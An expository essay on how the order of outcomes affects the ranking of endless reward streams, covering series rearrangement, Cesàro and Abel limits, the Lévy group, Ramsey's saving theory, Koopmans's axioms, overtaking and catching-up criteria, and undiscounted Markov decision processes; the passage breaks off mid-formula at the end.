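# How the order of outcomes affects the evaluation of agents with endless futures

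## What it means for an evaluation to depend on order

In an infinite-horizon decision problem, an agent goes on acting without a last step. Such problems arise in economics, when asking how much a nation should save for all future generations, and in engineering, when designing control systems with no planned end. The agent's choices produce an endless stream of rewards whose total is usually infinite or undefined, so totals cannot be used to rank courses of action. The usual remedies (a long-run average, a comparison of running totals, or a discount that is gradually removed) all take a limit, and a limit can change when the same outcomes come in a different order. Reordering a finite sum, such as 2 + 6 + 7, does not change its total. The same problem arises in ethics, where the terms may be the welfare of people spread over an infinite universe, and in decision theory, where they may be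 the possible results of a gamble.

### Two schedules for the same jobs

Suppose an agent has endless supplies of jobs worth 1 and jobs worth 0, and does one job at each step. Schedule A alternates between the two kinds. Schedule B repeats a cycle of one job worth 1 followed by two jobs worth 0.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
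| Reward under A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward under B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A's lead so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent eventually does every job under both schedules. It reaches the hundredth 1-job at step 199 under A and step 298 under B, and the hundredth 0-job at step 200 under A and step 150 under B. Yet it earns an average of 1/2 per step under A and 1/3 under B, so A's lead grows by one every six steps.

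Both schedules complete the same collection of jobs, which is a reason to call them equal. But A's running total is never behind B's, and from step 5 on it is always ahead. With a finite supply of jobs, the two comparisons would agree in the end. If the agent has 600 jobs of each kind, for example, B runs out of 0-jobs at step 900, when it is 150 behind. It then does only 1-jobs and catches up by step 1,200. With an endless supply, B never runs out of 0-jobs, so it never catches up.

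### Streams, limits and policies

A *stream* is an endless sequence of real numbers u = (u1, u2, u3, ...), and its *partial sum* at T is the sum of its first T terms. A sequence *converges* to a limit L if, for every positive margin, all its terms from some point on lie within that margin of L. Every sequence has a *lower limit* and an *upper limit*, though either may be infinite. When finite, the lower limit is the smallest number that the terms get arbitrarily close to infinitely often, and the upper limit is the largest. A sequence converges exactly when its lower and upper limits are the same finite number. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has lower limit 0 and upper limit 1, so it does not converge.

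The averages of a stream often converge even when the stream itself does not. The average of the first n terms of 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is 1/2 for even n and 1/2 + 1/(2n) for odd n, so it converges to 1/2. This limit of averages is called the *Cesàro limit* of the stream.

Discounting is the other common device. It multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. A reward of 1 at every step then has the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ brings the score back to the scale of a single reward. The *Abel limit* is the limit of this normalised sum as γ rises to 1. For 1, 0, 1, 0, ... the calculation is short:

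(1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + ...) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ²) = 1/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2.

Schedule B gives 1/(1 + γ + γ²), which tends to 1/3 as γ approaches 1. The Cesàro and Abel limits agree here. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) recalls that the lower and upper Cesàro limits of a bounded stream enclose its lower and upper Abel limits, though the two pairs can differ when the averages do not converge.

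While γ stays fixed, order matters because later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, schedule A scores about 0.526, and swapping its first two jobs lowers the score to 0.516. That loss is (1 − γ)², which disappears as γ rises to 1. Schedule B moves infinitely many jobs instead of two, and the gap between its score and A's does not disappear.

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which may use the whole history and may involve chance. A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state. When chance affects the rewards, the stream to evaluate is usually the stream of expected rewards.

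Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang describe an MDP with a single state and two actions, worth 1 and 0 (they read the numbers as costs). A policy that picks the action worth 1 with probability u_t at step t has expected reward u_t at that step, so every stream of numbers between 0 and 1 is the expected reward stream of some policy. Schedules A and B are two such policies. Neither is stationary in this MDP, because a stationary policy with only one state must use the same action probabilities at every step. Both would be stationary if the state also included the position in a six-step cycle. The model omits the identity of the jobs. An agent that always takes the action worth 1 has the stream 1, 1, 1, ... and never does a 0-job, which is different from doing the 0-jobs late.

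### Sums that change with the order

An infinite sum is *unconditional* if it has the same value in every order. This holds whenever the absolute values of its terms have a finite total. Finitely many terms then account for all but an arbitrarily small part of that total. Every reordering eventually includes those terms, and the remaining terms can change the result by no more than that small part. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are unconditional. Once each reward is multiplied by its weight, the products can be added in any order, and the score changes only if a reward moves to a date with a different weight.

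A *conditional* sum converges in some orders only. The standard example is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ... = ln 2, about 0.693.

Without the minus signs the terms add up to infinity. Now take one positive term and then two negative ones, and bracket each positive term with the negative term after it:

(1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + (1/5 − 1/10) − 1/12 + ...
= 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + ...

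Each term is half the corresponding term of the original series, so the sum is half of ln 2, about 0.347. The new series contains every term of the original exactly once. The same rearrangement turns schedule A into schedule B if positive terms stand for 1-jobs and negative terms stand for 0-jobs.

Bernhard Riemann proved that a conditional sum of real numbers can be reordered to give any real number. The positive terms of such a sum must add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity. If both totals were finite, the sum would be unconditional, and if only one were infinite, it would diverge. To reach a target such as 1, one adds positive terms until the running total exceeds it, then negative terms until it falls below, and repeats. For the series above, this gives 1 + 1/3 = 1.333, then −1/2 for 0.833, then +1/5 for 1.033, then −1/4 for 0.783, then +1/7 and +1/9 for 1.037. Because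 both totals are infinite, the running total can always cross the target again, and because each turn uses at least one term, every term is eventually included. At each switch, the running total differs from the target by no more than the last term added. Since the terms shrink to 0, the running total converges to the target. With small changes, the same method can make the total go to plus or minus infinity or oscillate forever.

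*The Rearrangement Number* (Blass, Brendle and colleagues, 2016) reports that Riemann submitted the proof at Göttingen in 1854 and that Richard Dedekind had it published in 1867, after Riemann's death. The paper also proves that for any list of reorderings numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even an endless one, some conditional sum keeps its value under every reordering on the list. To build such a sum, Blass and colleagues put so many zeros between the terms of a series like the one above that each listed reordering leaves all but finitely many of the non-zero terms in their original order. Testing a sum against a fixed list of reorderings therefore cannot show that it is unconditional.

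### Any average, or none

Reordering a stream with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s can also give it any long-run average from 0 to 1. For a target average r strictly between 0 and 1, the agent does a 1-job at step n if it has done fewer than rn of them so far, and otherwise does a 0-job. The number of 1-jobs done after n steps is then always between rn and rn + 1, so the average is within 1/n of r. This rule produces schedule A when r = 1/2 and schedule B when r = 1/3. For an average of 0, the agent does 1-jobs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, and so on. It still does every 1-job, but their share of the steps tends to 0. Exchanging the two kinds of job gives an average of 1.

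In some orders, the average never converges. Suppose an agent does 1-jobs until the average exceeds 2/3, then 0-jobs until it is below 1/3, and repeats this forever. The runs have lengths 1, 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and keep doubling, and the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3.

The *density* of a set of positions is the Cesàro limit of the stream that has a 1 at each of those positions and a 0 elsewhere. *Density cardinals* (Brech, Brendle and Telles, 2024) states that a set with infinitely many members and infinitely many non-members can be reordered to have any density from 0 to 1, or none, and presents this as the counterpart of Riemann's theorem. The paper's argument also shows that if such a set has a density, reordering it makes the running share of 1s swing all the way between 0 and 1, except for a "meagre" set of reorderings, which is a topologist's term for a negligible one. This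 is because any initial schedule of jobs can be continued with a run of 1-jobs long enough to bring the running share close to 1, and then with an even longer run of 0-jobs that brings it close to 0.

Reordering a bounded stream can change its long-run average only if the stream does not converge. Any reordering of a convergent sequence converges to the same limit, so the stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... has average 0 in every order.

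### Reorderings that leave averages alone

Many reorderings leave the average of every bounded stream unchanged. Let d_n be the number of terms that a reordering moves from the first n positions to positions beyond n. If d_n/n tends to 0 as n grows, the reordering changes no such average.

To prove this, suppose no term is larger than M in absolute value. The reordering moves d_n terms out of the first n positions, so d_n other terms must take their places. The remaining terms appear in both partial sums and cancel. The sums therefore differ by at most 2M·d_n, and the averages by at most 2M·d_n/n, which tends to 0. For a stream of 0s and 1s, the bound on the difference between the sums improves to d_n, and Alam and Das (2026), in *On Lévy type subgroups of the symmetric group of ω*, prove it in that form by the same count. The shuffle from A to B meets the improved bound exactly. In the first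 6k steps, A does 3k of the 1-jobs and B does 2k, and the shuffle moves k jobs from the first 6k positions to later ones. Dividing k by 6k gives 1/6, which is the difference between the averages 1/2 and 1/3.

Every finite reordering passes the test, since d_n is 0 once n is large. Swapping neighbours all along the stream also passes, since d_n is never more than 1, as does any reordering that delays no job by more than a fixed number of steps. Blümlinger and Obata (1991), in *Permutations preserving Cesàro mean, densities of natural numbers and uniform distribution*, give a broader case. A reordering passes if it moves jobs only within consecutive blocks of the stream, and the end of each block divided by the end of the previous block tends to 1. The stretches between successive square numbers meet this condition, so delays can grow without bound as long as they are small in proportion to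 the date.

Reorderings that pass the test form the *Lévy group*, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy. Sleziak and Ziman (2013), in *Lévy group and density measures*, give an equivalent condition: outside a set of positions of density 0, an item's new position divided by its old position tends to 1. Schedule B fails this condition because it delays 1-jobs to dates about one and a half times as late.

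Whether the test is also necessary depends on which streams' averages a reordering has to preserve. Sleziak and Ziman quote a lemma that a reordering passes if and only if, for every stream of 0s and 1s, the difference between the running averages before and after tends to 0. This includes streams whose running averages never converge. If the aim is only to preserve averages that exist, the test is stricter than necessary, as Blümlinger and Obata point out. Swapping adjacent blocks, a device that Alam and Das use for related densities, gives an example. Suppose that for N = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the terms at positions N + 1 to 2N trade places with those at positions 2N + 1 to 3N. Half of the first 2N terms move beyond position 2N, so the reordering fails the test. But if a bounded stream has average a, the terms in each long block add up to nearly a times the block's length, so the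 swap leaves the average unchanged. The swap can still affect a stream that has no average. For example, if a stream has 1s exactly at positions N + 1 to 2N for each of these N, the upper limit of its running averages falls from 5/9 to 10/27.

Nathanson and Parikh prove in *Density of sets of natural numbers and the Lévy group* that if every set with a density still has one after a reordering, then the reordering leaves all those densities unchanged. The shuffle from A to B changes some averages, so it must leave some other streams with no average at all. One such stream alternates between the patterns 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1, following each for a stretch far longer than everything before it. Its average is 1/2 before the shuffle, but afterwards its running average keeps swinging between values near 1/3 and values near 2/3.

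The test works only for bounded rewards, and it protects averages but not totals. The running averages of the unbounded sequence −1, 2, −3, 4, ... have upper limit 1/2, and swapping each pair of neighbours raises it to 3/2. The series for ln 2 shows the problem with totals. It contains the terms 1/p and −1/(p + 1) for every odd prime p. Primes become ever rarer, so these terms occupy positions of density 0, yet the sum of all the 1/p is infinite. Applying Riemann's method to these terms alone, with every other term left in place, can therefore bring the series to any sum. Such reorderings can affect criteria that compare running totals, such as overtaking, even though they cannot change the long-run average of bounded rewards.

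### Three things called "order"

So far, order has meant the order of the terms in time. In a decision process, the agent does one job before another, so a reordered stream describes a different course of events. One can still argue that this difference should not affect the evaluation, and much of the literature on future generations debates the question.

"Order" can also mean the order in which one takes two limits. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, and we score only its first T steps with the normalised discounted sum, which equals 1 − γ^T. The score tends to 1 if T goes to infinity before γ rises to 1, but to 0 if γ rises to 1 first, even though the order of the rewards is unchanged. The score depends on how the horizon T compares with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards carry substantial weight. At T = 1,000, the score is above 0.9999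 for γ = 0.99 and about 0.001 for γ = 0.999999.

The remaining sense of order is an enumeration that someone chooses for things with no order of their own. Cosmologists face this choice when they ask how common a kind of event is in a universe that contains infinitely many events of every possible kind. Guth's *Eternal inflation and its implications* illustrates the problem with whole numbers. Half of them are odd if one counts in the usual order, but two thirds are odd if one lists them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ..., with two odd numbers before each even one. Both lists contain every whole number once. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, count events up to a cutoff time and then let the cutoff go to infinity. This gives definite ratios, but the ratios can depend crucially on the time variable used, and Guth and Vanchurin do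 not claim to know which one is right.

The same collection can have several orders at once, so one has to say which of them counts. Lee, in *A Puzzle about Sums*, discusses a scale that holds iron balls of 1, 1/3, 1/5, ... kg and balloons that lift 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, ... kg. Adding balls and balloons alternately brings the reading to ln 2, about 0.69 kg. The philosopher Øystein Linnebo, who introduced the puzzle, accepts that the weight depends on the order of weighing. Daniel Hoek objected that one could then unload the scale in a different order, repeatedly removing two balls and then one balloon. The weights removed add up to one and a half times ln 2, about 1.04 kg, so the empty scale ought to read −0.35 kg. Lee concludes that the weight depends on how the items are arranged in space, not on the order of loading. It is the limit of the weights inside ever larger spheres, provided that the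 limit is the same around every centre. On this view, if someone loads the items in the original sequence but crowds the iron together and spreads the balloons ever more thinly, the collection is infinitely heavy. If instead each item of value 1, −1/2, 1/3, ... is in its own universe, with no distance or direction between any two of them, the items have no order in time or space. Lee finds no non-arbitrary way to add up their values and leaves the total undefined.

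## Comparing endless futures by running totals, 1928–1970

Welfare spread over time has a natural order, from earlier to later, and the economists who first compared endless futures built that order into their criteria. They wanted to know how much a nation should save. Saving lowers consumption now and raises it later, so the answer depends on how one weighs a short sacrifice against a gain that may never end.

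### Ramsey's distance from bliss

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, imagined a community that lasts forever, has a constant population and constant tastes, and divides its output between consumption and investment. He called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, and refused to do so. This left him with infinite totals. For example, a future worth 1 a year and a future worth 2 a year both add up to infinity.

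Ramsey's remedy was to add up how far each plan's utility falls short of a maximum and look for the plan with the smallest total. He assumed that economic means can never raise the rate of enjoyment beyond some finite level, and he called the highest rate the community can reach or approach *bliss*, or B. The shortfall in each period is B minus that period's utility. With B = 1, the stream 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... has a total shortfall of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. If the community first waits one period at 0, the total is 2. Subtracting the same B from every period of every plan doesn't change the differences between plans, so the method still ranks plans by utility. A plan that stays below bliss by a fixed amount forever has an infinite shortfall, and Ramsey judged it infinitely worse than a plan that approaches bliss.

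Under the best plan, the rate of saving multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption (the extra utility from one more pound of it) always equals B minus current utility. Ramsey credits John Maynard Keynes with a short argument for this rule. If a community saving £z a year spends £1 more, it gains the marginal utility of that pound but needs an extra 1/z of a year to build up the same capital, which delays its whole approach to bliss by that much. It therefore has 1/z of a year more at its present level and 1/z of a year less at bliss, a loss of (B − current utility)/z. At the best rate of saving, the gain equals the loss. On an illustrative scale with bliss at 8, Ramsey found that a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Spending the other £200 gives a utility of 3 and a marginal utility of about 1/60 per pound, which satisfies the rule because 300 × 1/60 = 5 = 8 − 3.

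Keynes's argument rests on the loss from a delay. For any stream u, (c, u) denotes u postponed by one period, with the term c put in front. The total of the first T terms of u minus the total of the first T terms of (c, u) is u_T − c, because all the other terms cancel. If u tends to the bliss level B, the loss tends to B − c. If u does not converge, neither does the loss, which makes comparison by running totals difficult.

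### When there is no finite shortfall to minimise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) examines an economy in which capital earns a constant return and utility can approach bliss but never reach it. If consumption C gives utility −1/C, then bliss is 0 and marginal utility is 1/C². Ramsey's rule then makes saving equal to C, so the community saves half its output, whatever the return.

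If utility is instead the logarithm of C, it has no upper bound. A community that saves a larger share of output consumes less at first, but its consumption grows faster. At a return of 5% a year, the running total of utility from saving 60% passes the total from saving 50% after about 89 years. Saving 99% passes saving 98% after about 2,770 years. For any such plan, one that saves more eventually gives a higher total, but a community that saves everything never consumes anything.

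The mathematician David Gale gave an even simpler case. A community owns a cake that neither grows nor spoils, and extra cake is worth less the more one eats. If a plan gives two generations unequal shares, evening them out makes the plan better. The best plan would therefore have to give every generation the same share, but with infinitely many generations that share is zero, which is the worst plan of all. Population growth can also leave no plan that is best. In the growth model that Tjalling Koopmans presented in 1965, printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, giving weight to population size can mean that it is always better to delay the benefits of an initial sacrifice still further.

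Even where bliss exists, utility may approach it too slowly for the total shortfall to be finite. For example, shortfalls of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... tend to 0 but add up to infinity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sukhamoy Chakravarty observed in 1962 that Ramsey's shortfall need not be finite, and that relying on Ramsey's rule alone could then lead to absurd results.

### Koopmans's axioms and impatience

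Discounting makes all bounded streams comparable, and Ramsey himself studied it later in his paper. He argued that the rate had to be constant for successive generations to share one system of preferences. If the rate were higher for the first fifty years, for example, people in 1928 and people in 2000 would disagree about how to weigh the year 2000 against 2050.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, turned this kind of consistency into an axiom. He did not start from a sum of utilities. He asked what follows if a planner can score whole consumption programmes so that the scores meet these conditions:

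- **Continuity:** programmes that are close to each other in every period have scores that are close.
- **Sensitivity:** a change in the first period's consumption can change the score.
- **No complementarity over time:** how one ranks options for the first period does not depend on what comes later, and how one ranks later programmes does not depend on the first period.
- **Stationarity:** putting the same first term in front of two programmes leaves their ranking unchanged.
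- **Extremes:** there is a best programme and a worst one.

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains that the scores are ordinal, so only the ranking they produce is meaningful. Koopmans still proved that the conditions imply impatience for broad classes of programmes. Impatience means that if an earlier period has more utility than a later one, swapping the two makes the programme worse.

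The reason is easiest to see if the score is also assumed to be a weighted sum, w1u1 + w2u2 + w3u3 + ..., with positive weights. Under stationarity, a common first term makes no difference, so the weights w2, w3, w4, ... must give the same ranking of futures as w1, w2, w3, .... Each weight is then the same multiple β of the one before. The stream 1, 1, 1, ... scores w1(1 + β + β² + ...), which is finite only if β is below 1, so the weights must shrink over time. Koopmans derived impatience without assuming a sum. In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that continuity and a preference for more welfare are enough to rule out treating all generations equally.

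Koopmans kept looking for alternatives despite his theorem. The economist Tapan Mitra, quoted in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, describes him as "quite uncomfortable with the result". Keeping both stationarity and equal treatment requires giving up something else, and the growth economists of the 1960s gave up the continuous score.

### Overtaking and catching-up

The earlier plan with shortfalls 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... has an infinite total shortfall, and so does a second plan whose shortfalls are larger by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. But the first plan's lead in running total utility tends to 1, and that lead is enough to rank the two plans. Let S_T be the sum of u − v over the first T periods, which is the lead of u over v at that point.

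- Under the *overtaking criterion* of Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (both 1965), u is at least as good as v if, from some time on, S_T is never below 0.
- Under the *catching-up criterion* of Gale (1967), u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of S_T is at least 0. For every positive margin, in other words, there is a time after which u is never behind by more than that margin.

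Under either criterion, u is strictly better than v if the condition holds for u against v but not for v against u. The streams are equally good if it holds both ways, and not comparable if it holds neither way. The names of the criteria vary between authors. *Generalized time-invariant overtaking* (Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee, 2008) uses "catching up" for the first, and work on Markov decision processes often uses "overtaking" for the second.

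| Successive values of S_T | Overtaking | Catching-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | u better | u better |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | u better | u better |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ... | u better | equal |
| 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ... | not comparable | equal |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, ... | not comparable | not comparable |

The third row comes from an example in Jonsson and Voorneveld's *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (2018). Let u be a stream of positive terms with a finite total, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and compare it with (0, u). After T periods, the running total of u is ahead by u_T, because the other terms cancel as they did in the calculation of the loss from a delay. This lead is always positive, so u overtakes (0, u). It also tends to 0, so catching-up ranks the two streams equally, as does comparing their full totals, which are the same (1 for the stream above). The Stanford Encyclopedia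 states that overtaking reduces to comparing totals when the totals converge. That is true when the totals differ, but in this example overtaking ranks u higher even though the totals are equal.

This disagreement does not depend on the order of outcomes. The term-by-term differences are 1/2, −1/4, −1/8, −1/16, and so on. Added in any order, their running total is positive once it includes the 1/2, because finitely many of the negative terms never fully cancel it.

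Where Ramsey's device works, catching-up gives the same answer, because the bliss level cancels from the difference and S_T tends to the shortfall of v minus the shortfall of u. Both criteria also satisfy stationarity, and reordering finitely many outcomes doesn't change their rankings. Neither can be represented by a continuous score. For any ε > 0, the stream ε, ε, ε, ... eventually builds up a larger total than 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., so it ranks higher. As ε shrinks to 0, the first stream approaches 0, 0, 0, ..., which ranks lower. A continuous score would have to rank this limit at least as high as 1, 0, 0, 0, ....

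### The alternating pair and the time grid

Let x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The lead of x runs 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., so x is strictly better under both criteria. Since y is simply (0, x), this is again a question about the cost of a delay, and here the cost never settles. (The limit-discounted criterion puts it at 1/2.)

Suppose each period is half a year. The community with stream x gets one unit between January and June of each year, and the community with stream y gets one unit between July and December. If the accounts close each December, both communities have received the same total at every closing date, so the lead is 0 and they tie. If the accounts close each June instead, the lead is 1 at every closing date and x wins, even though the events and their order are the same.

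Checking the lead S_T on a coarser grid of dates can only raise its lower limit and lower its upper limit. Under catching-up, the choice of grid therefore doesn't affect the verdict if S_T converges. If S_T oscillates, a coarser grid can turn a win into a tie, or an undecided case into a win. For example, a lead of 1, −1, 1, −1, ... is undecided over all dates, but u wins on the odd dates alone and v wins on the even ones. Under overtaking, the grid can matter even when S_T converges. A lead of 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ... tends to 0 but keeps changing sign, so the two streams are not comparable. On the odd dates alone, the lead is always positive and u wins.

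A criterion can also treat x and y as equal. Under one that Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel proposed in 2003, u is at least as good as v if, for some block length k, S_T is at least 0 whenever T is a multiple of k. With k = 2, x and y tie. This criterion violates stationarity, as must any criterion that satisfies Strong Pareto and treats x and y as equal. If x and y are equal, then by stationarity (0, x) and (0, y) are equal too. Since (0, x) is y, it follows that x, y and (0, y) are all equal. But (0, y) is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which is x with its first 1 lowered to 0, so Strong Pareto makes it worse than x.

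Keeping the strict verdict has a cost as well. Asheim and colleagues point out that swapping the odd and even periods of both streams turns x into y and y into x, so it reverses the ranking. Such swaps of neighbours leave the long-run averages of bounded streams unchanged. In the published version of the paper, Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010) give the first stream a more secure lead by raising its first term to 3/2. The lead now runs 3/2, 1/2, 3/2, 1/2, .... They then move the second term of both streams to the front, every other even-placed term two places earlier, and every odd-placed term two places later:

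| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stream, reordered | 0 | 0 | 3/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second stream, reordered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lead of the first | −1 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 |

After the reordering, a stream that was always at least 1/2 ahead is always at least 1/2 behind. From the third position on, each reordered partial sum includes one more even-placed term and one fewer odd-placed term than the original sum, which permanently lowers the lead by 2.

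### Brock's axioms

In *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion* (1970), William Brock asked which assumptions lead to overtaking. He began with finite programmes, represented as streams that stay at a baseline of 0 after some date T. For each T, he assumed a complete and continuous ranking of these programmes in which preferences over what happens in some periods do not depend on what happens in the others. If at least three periods matter, then by a standard theorem the ranking can be represented by a sum of utilities, one for each period. Brock's last axiom extends the ranking to endless programmes. One programme is better than another exactly when, for every sufficiently late T, the first is better when both are cut off at T.

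The axioms do not require the same utility function in every period, so equal treatment of generations is a further assumption. The last axiom makes order matter because it cuts streams off after their first T terms, and reordering a stream can change those terms. If "better" in this axiom means strictly better, the alternating pair stays unranked, because x and y tie whenever T is even. If the axiom uses "at least as good" instead, x ranks above y.

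Catching-up does not satisfy Brock's axiom. The stream 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... is strictly better than its postponed version when both are cut off at any date, yet catching-up ranks the endless streams as equal. Jonsson and Voorneveld use a weaker axiom, which catching-up does satisfy: if u is at least as good as v at every sufficiently late cut-off, then u is at least as good overall. Catching-up also ranks two streams by the sum of their differences whenever that sum converges, which overtaking does not always do.

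### Plans that no rival leaves behind

An optimal plan must be at least as good as every feasible rival, so it must be comparable with all of them, which is hard to meet when leads can oscillate forever. Brock's *On Existence of Weakly Maximal Programs in Von Neumann Growth Models* uses a weaker condition. A plan u is *weakly maximal* if, for every feasible rival v, the lower limit of v's lead over u is at most 0, whereas optimality under catching-up requires the upper limit to be at most 0. A rival therefore prevents u from being weakly maximal only if it gets ahead and stays ahead by some fixed margin.

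An earlier theorem guaranteed an optimal plan in a general growth model if utility was strictly concave at the best constant programme, meaning that a mixture of that programme and any other gives more utility than the average of the two. Brock called this hypothesis objectionable and showed that, without it, a weakly maximal plan exists if the best constant programme is unique, the starting stock is sufficient, the technology is productive and doing nothing is possible. He also gave an example that meets these conditions even though the best constant programme does not outgrow every rival.

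When the choice is between x and (1/2, x), both plans are weakly maximal but neither is optimal, because the difference between their running totals alternates between 1/2 and −1/2. In Gale's cake economy, no plan is even weakly maximal, because evening out two unequal shares puts the running total permanently ahead by a fixed amount.

Two weakly maximal plans need not be equally good, because they may not be comparable. Neither (1/2, x) nor (1/4, x) is comparable with x, although (1/4, x) is plainly worse than (1/2, x). A plan can also be weakly maximal when catching-up ranks it strictly below another available plan. In a choice between x and y, catching-up ranks y lower, but both are weakly maximal because the lead of x keeps returning to 0. This result depends on the dates at which the totals are compared. If the accounts close each June, the lead of x is 1 on every closing date, and y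 is no longer weakly maximal.

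## Decision processes without discounting, 1957–1969 and since

While growth economists compared whole plans, mathematicians were developing dynamic programming, a method for working out a plan one decision at a time. It rests on a principle Richard Bellman stated in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954): whatever the first decisions of an optimal policy are, the later ones must be optimal for the resulting state. Bellman named the Markov decision process in 1957.

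With discounting, the principle turns an endless problem into an equation. The best value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the expected best value of the next state. Ronald Howard's 1960 book showed how to solve this equation for a *finite MDP*, which has finitely many states and actions. Without discounting, the values are usually infinite and the equation cannot be used to choose an action. David Blackwell took up this case in 1962. In his abstract, reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica, he called it "substantially more difficult" and treated it as a limiting case of discounting.

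### What average reward leaves out

The average reward of a policy from a given starting state is the lower limit of its expected reward per step over the first T steps. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, these averages converge. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) explains that this is because the policy's expected rewards are the sum of a repeating cycle and a remainder that shrinks exponentially. The average over the cycle is the policy's *gain*. Averages that oscillate forever, like those in the job schedules earlier, require a policy that changes with time or an infinite set of states.

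Average reward does not depend on any finite stretch of rewards. If two streams differ only in their first N terms, and by at most D in each, their averages over T steps differ by at most ND/T, which tends to 0 as T grows. An agent that loses 1,000 at each of the first million steps and then earns 1 forever has the same average as one that earns 1 from the start. Even infinitely many losses of bounded size leave the average unchanged if the share of steps on which they fall tends to 0, as it does when they fall on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

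### A choice that running totals cannot settle

Running totals do register early rewards, but in a decision process they may never agree on a winner. Jonsson adapts an example from Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller. The agent starts in state s1 and makes a single choice. Action a1 pays 2 and leads to s2, while action a2 pays c and leads to s3. From then on the agent alternates between s2 and s3 whatever it does, earning 0 on the way from s2 to s3 and 2 on the way back. The two streams are

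u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) after a1, and v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) after a2.

Both have an average of 1, so average reward permits a1 even when c is a million. The running totals compare as follows:

| Steps T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of u | 2 − c | −c | 2 − c | −c | 2 − c | −c |
| Average of the leads so far | 2 − c | 1 − c | 4/3 − c | 1 − c | 6/5 − c | 1 − c |

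If c lies strictly between 0 and 2, u is ahead after every odd step and behind after every even step. The two streams cannot be compared under catching-up, so neither action is optimal. Choosing at random does not help, because a mixture of the two actions still falls behind each of them at every other step.

Since v is (c, u), the question is again how much value is lost by delaying u. The choice between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and the same sequence postponed with 1/2 in front is this example at half scale, with c = 1. Growth economists accepted both plans as weakly maximal. In operations research, Arthur Veinott proposed a way to choose between them.

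### Veinott's average of the leads

In 1966 Veinott suggested averaging the running totals themselves. Under his *average-overtaking criterion*, u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of

(S_1 + S_2 + ... + S_T)/T

is at least 0, where S_t is the lead of u after t steps. In the example this average tends to 1 − c. The agent should therefore choose a1 if c is below 1 and a2 if c is above 1, and at c = 1 the two are equally good. Delaying u by one step costs exactly its long-run average.

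In *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, Denardo and Miller (1968) confirmed Veinott's conjecture that with finitely many states, some stationary policy is optimal in this sense. Jonsson later derived the criterion's results for stationary policies from axioms.

The first difference, u_1 − v_1, is part of all T leads, the second is part of T − 1 of them, and so on. Averaging the leads is therefore the same as adding up the differences with weights 1, 1 − 1/T, 1 − 2/T, ..., which fall linearly to 1/T at step T. The average is also the expected lead if the process stops at a random step between 1 and T, with every step equally likely.

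The ranking depends on giving those dates equal weight. A coarser time grid can change it, as with the alternating pair in growth theory. Comparing totals only after even steps ranks v higher for any positive c, while comparing them only after odd steps ranks u higher for any c below 2.

### Gain, bias and further terms

Discounting gives another way to compare policies with the same gain. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the discounted value for γ close to 1 is

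g/(1 − γ) + h + (1 − γ)k + terms in higher powers of (1 − γ).

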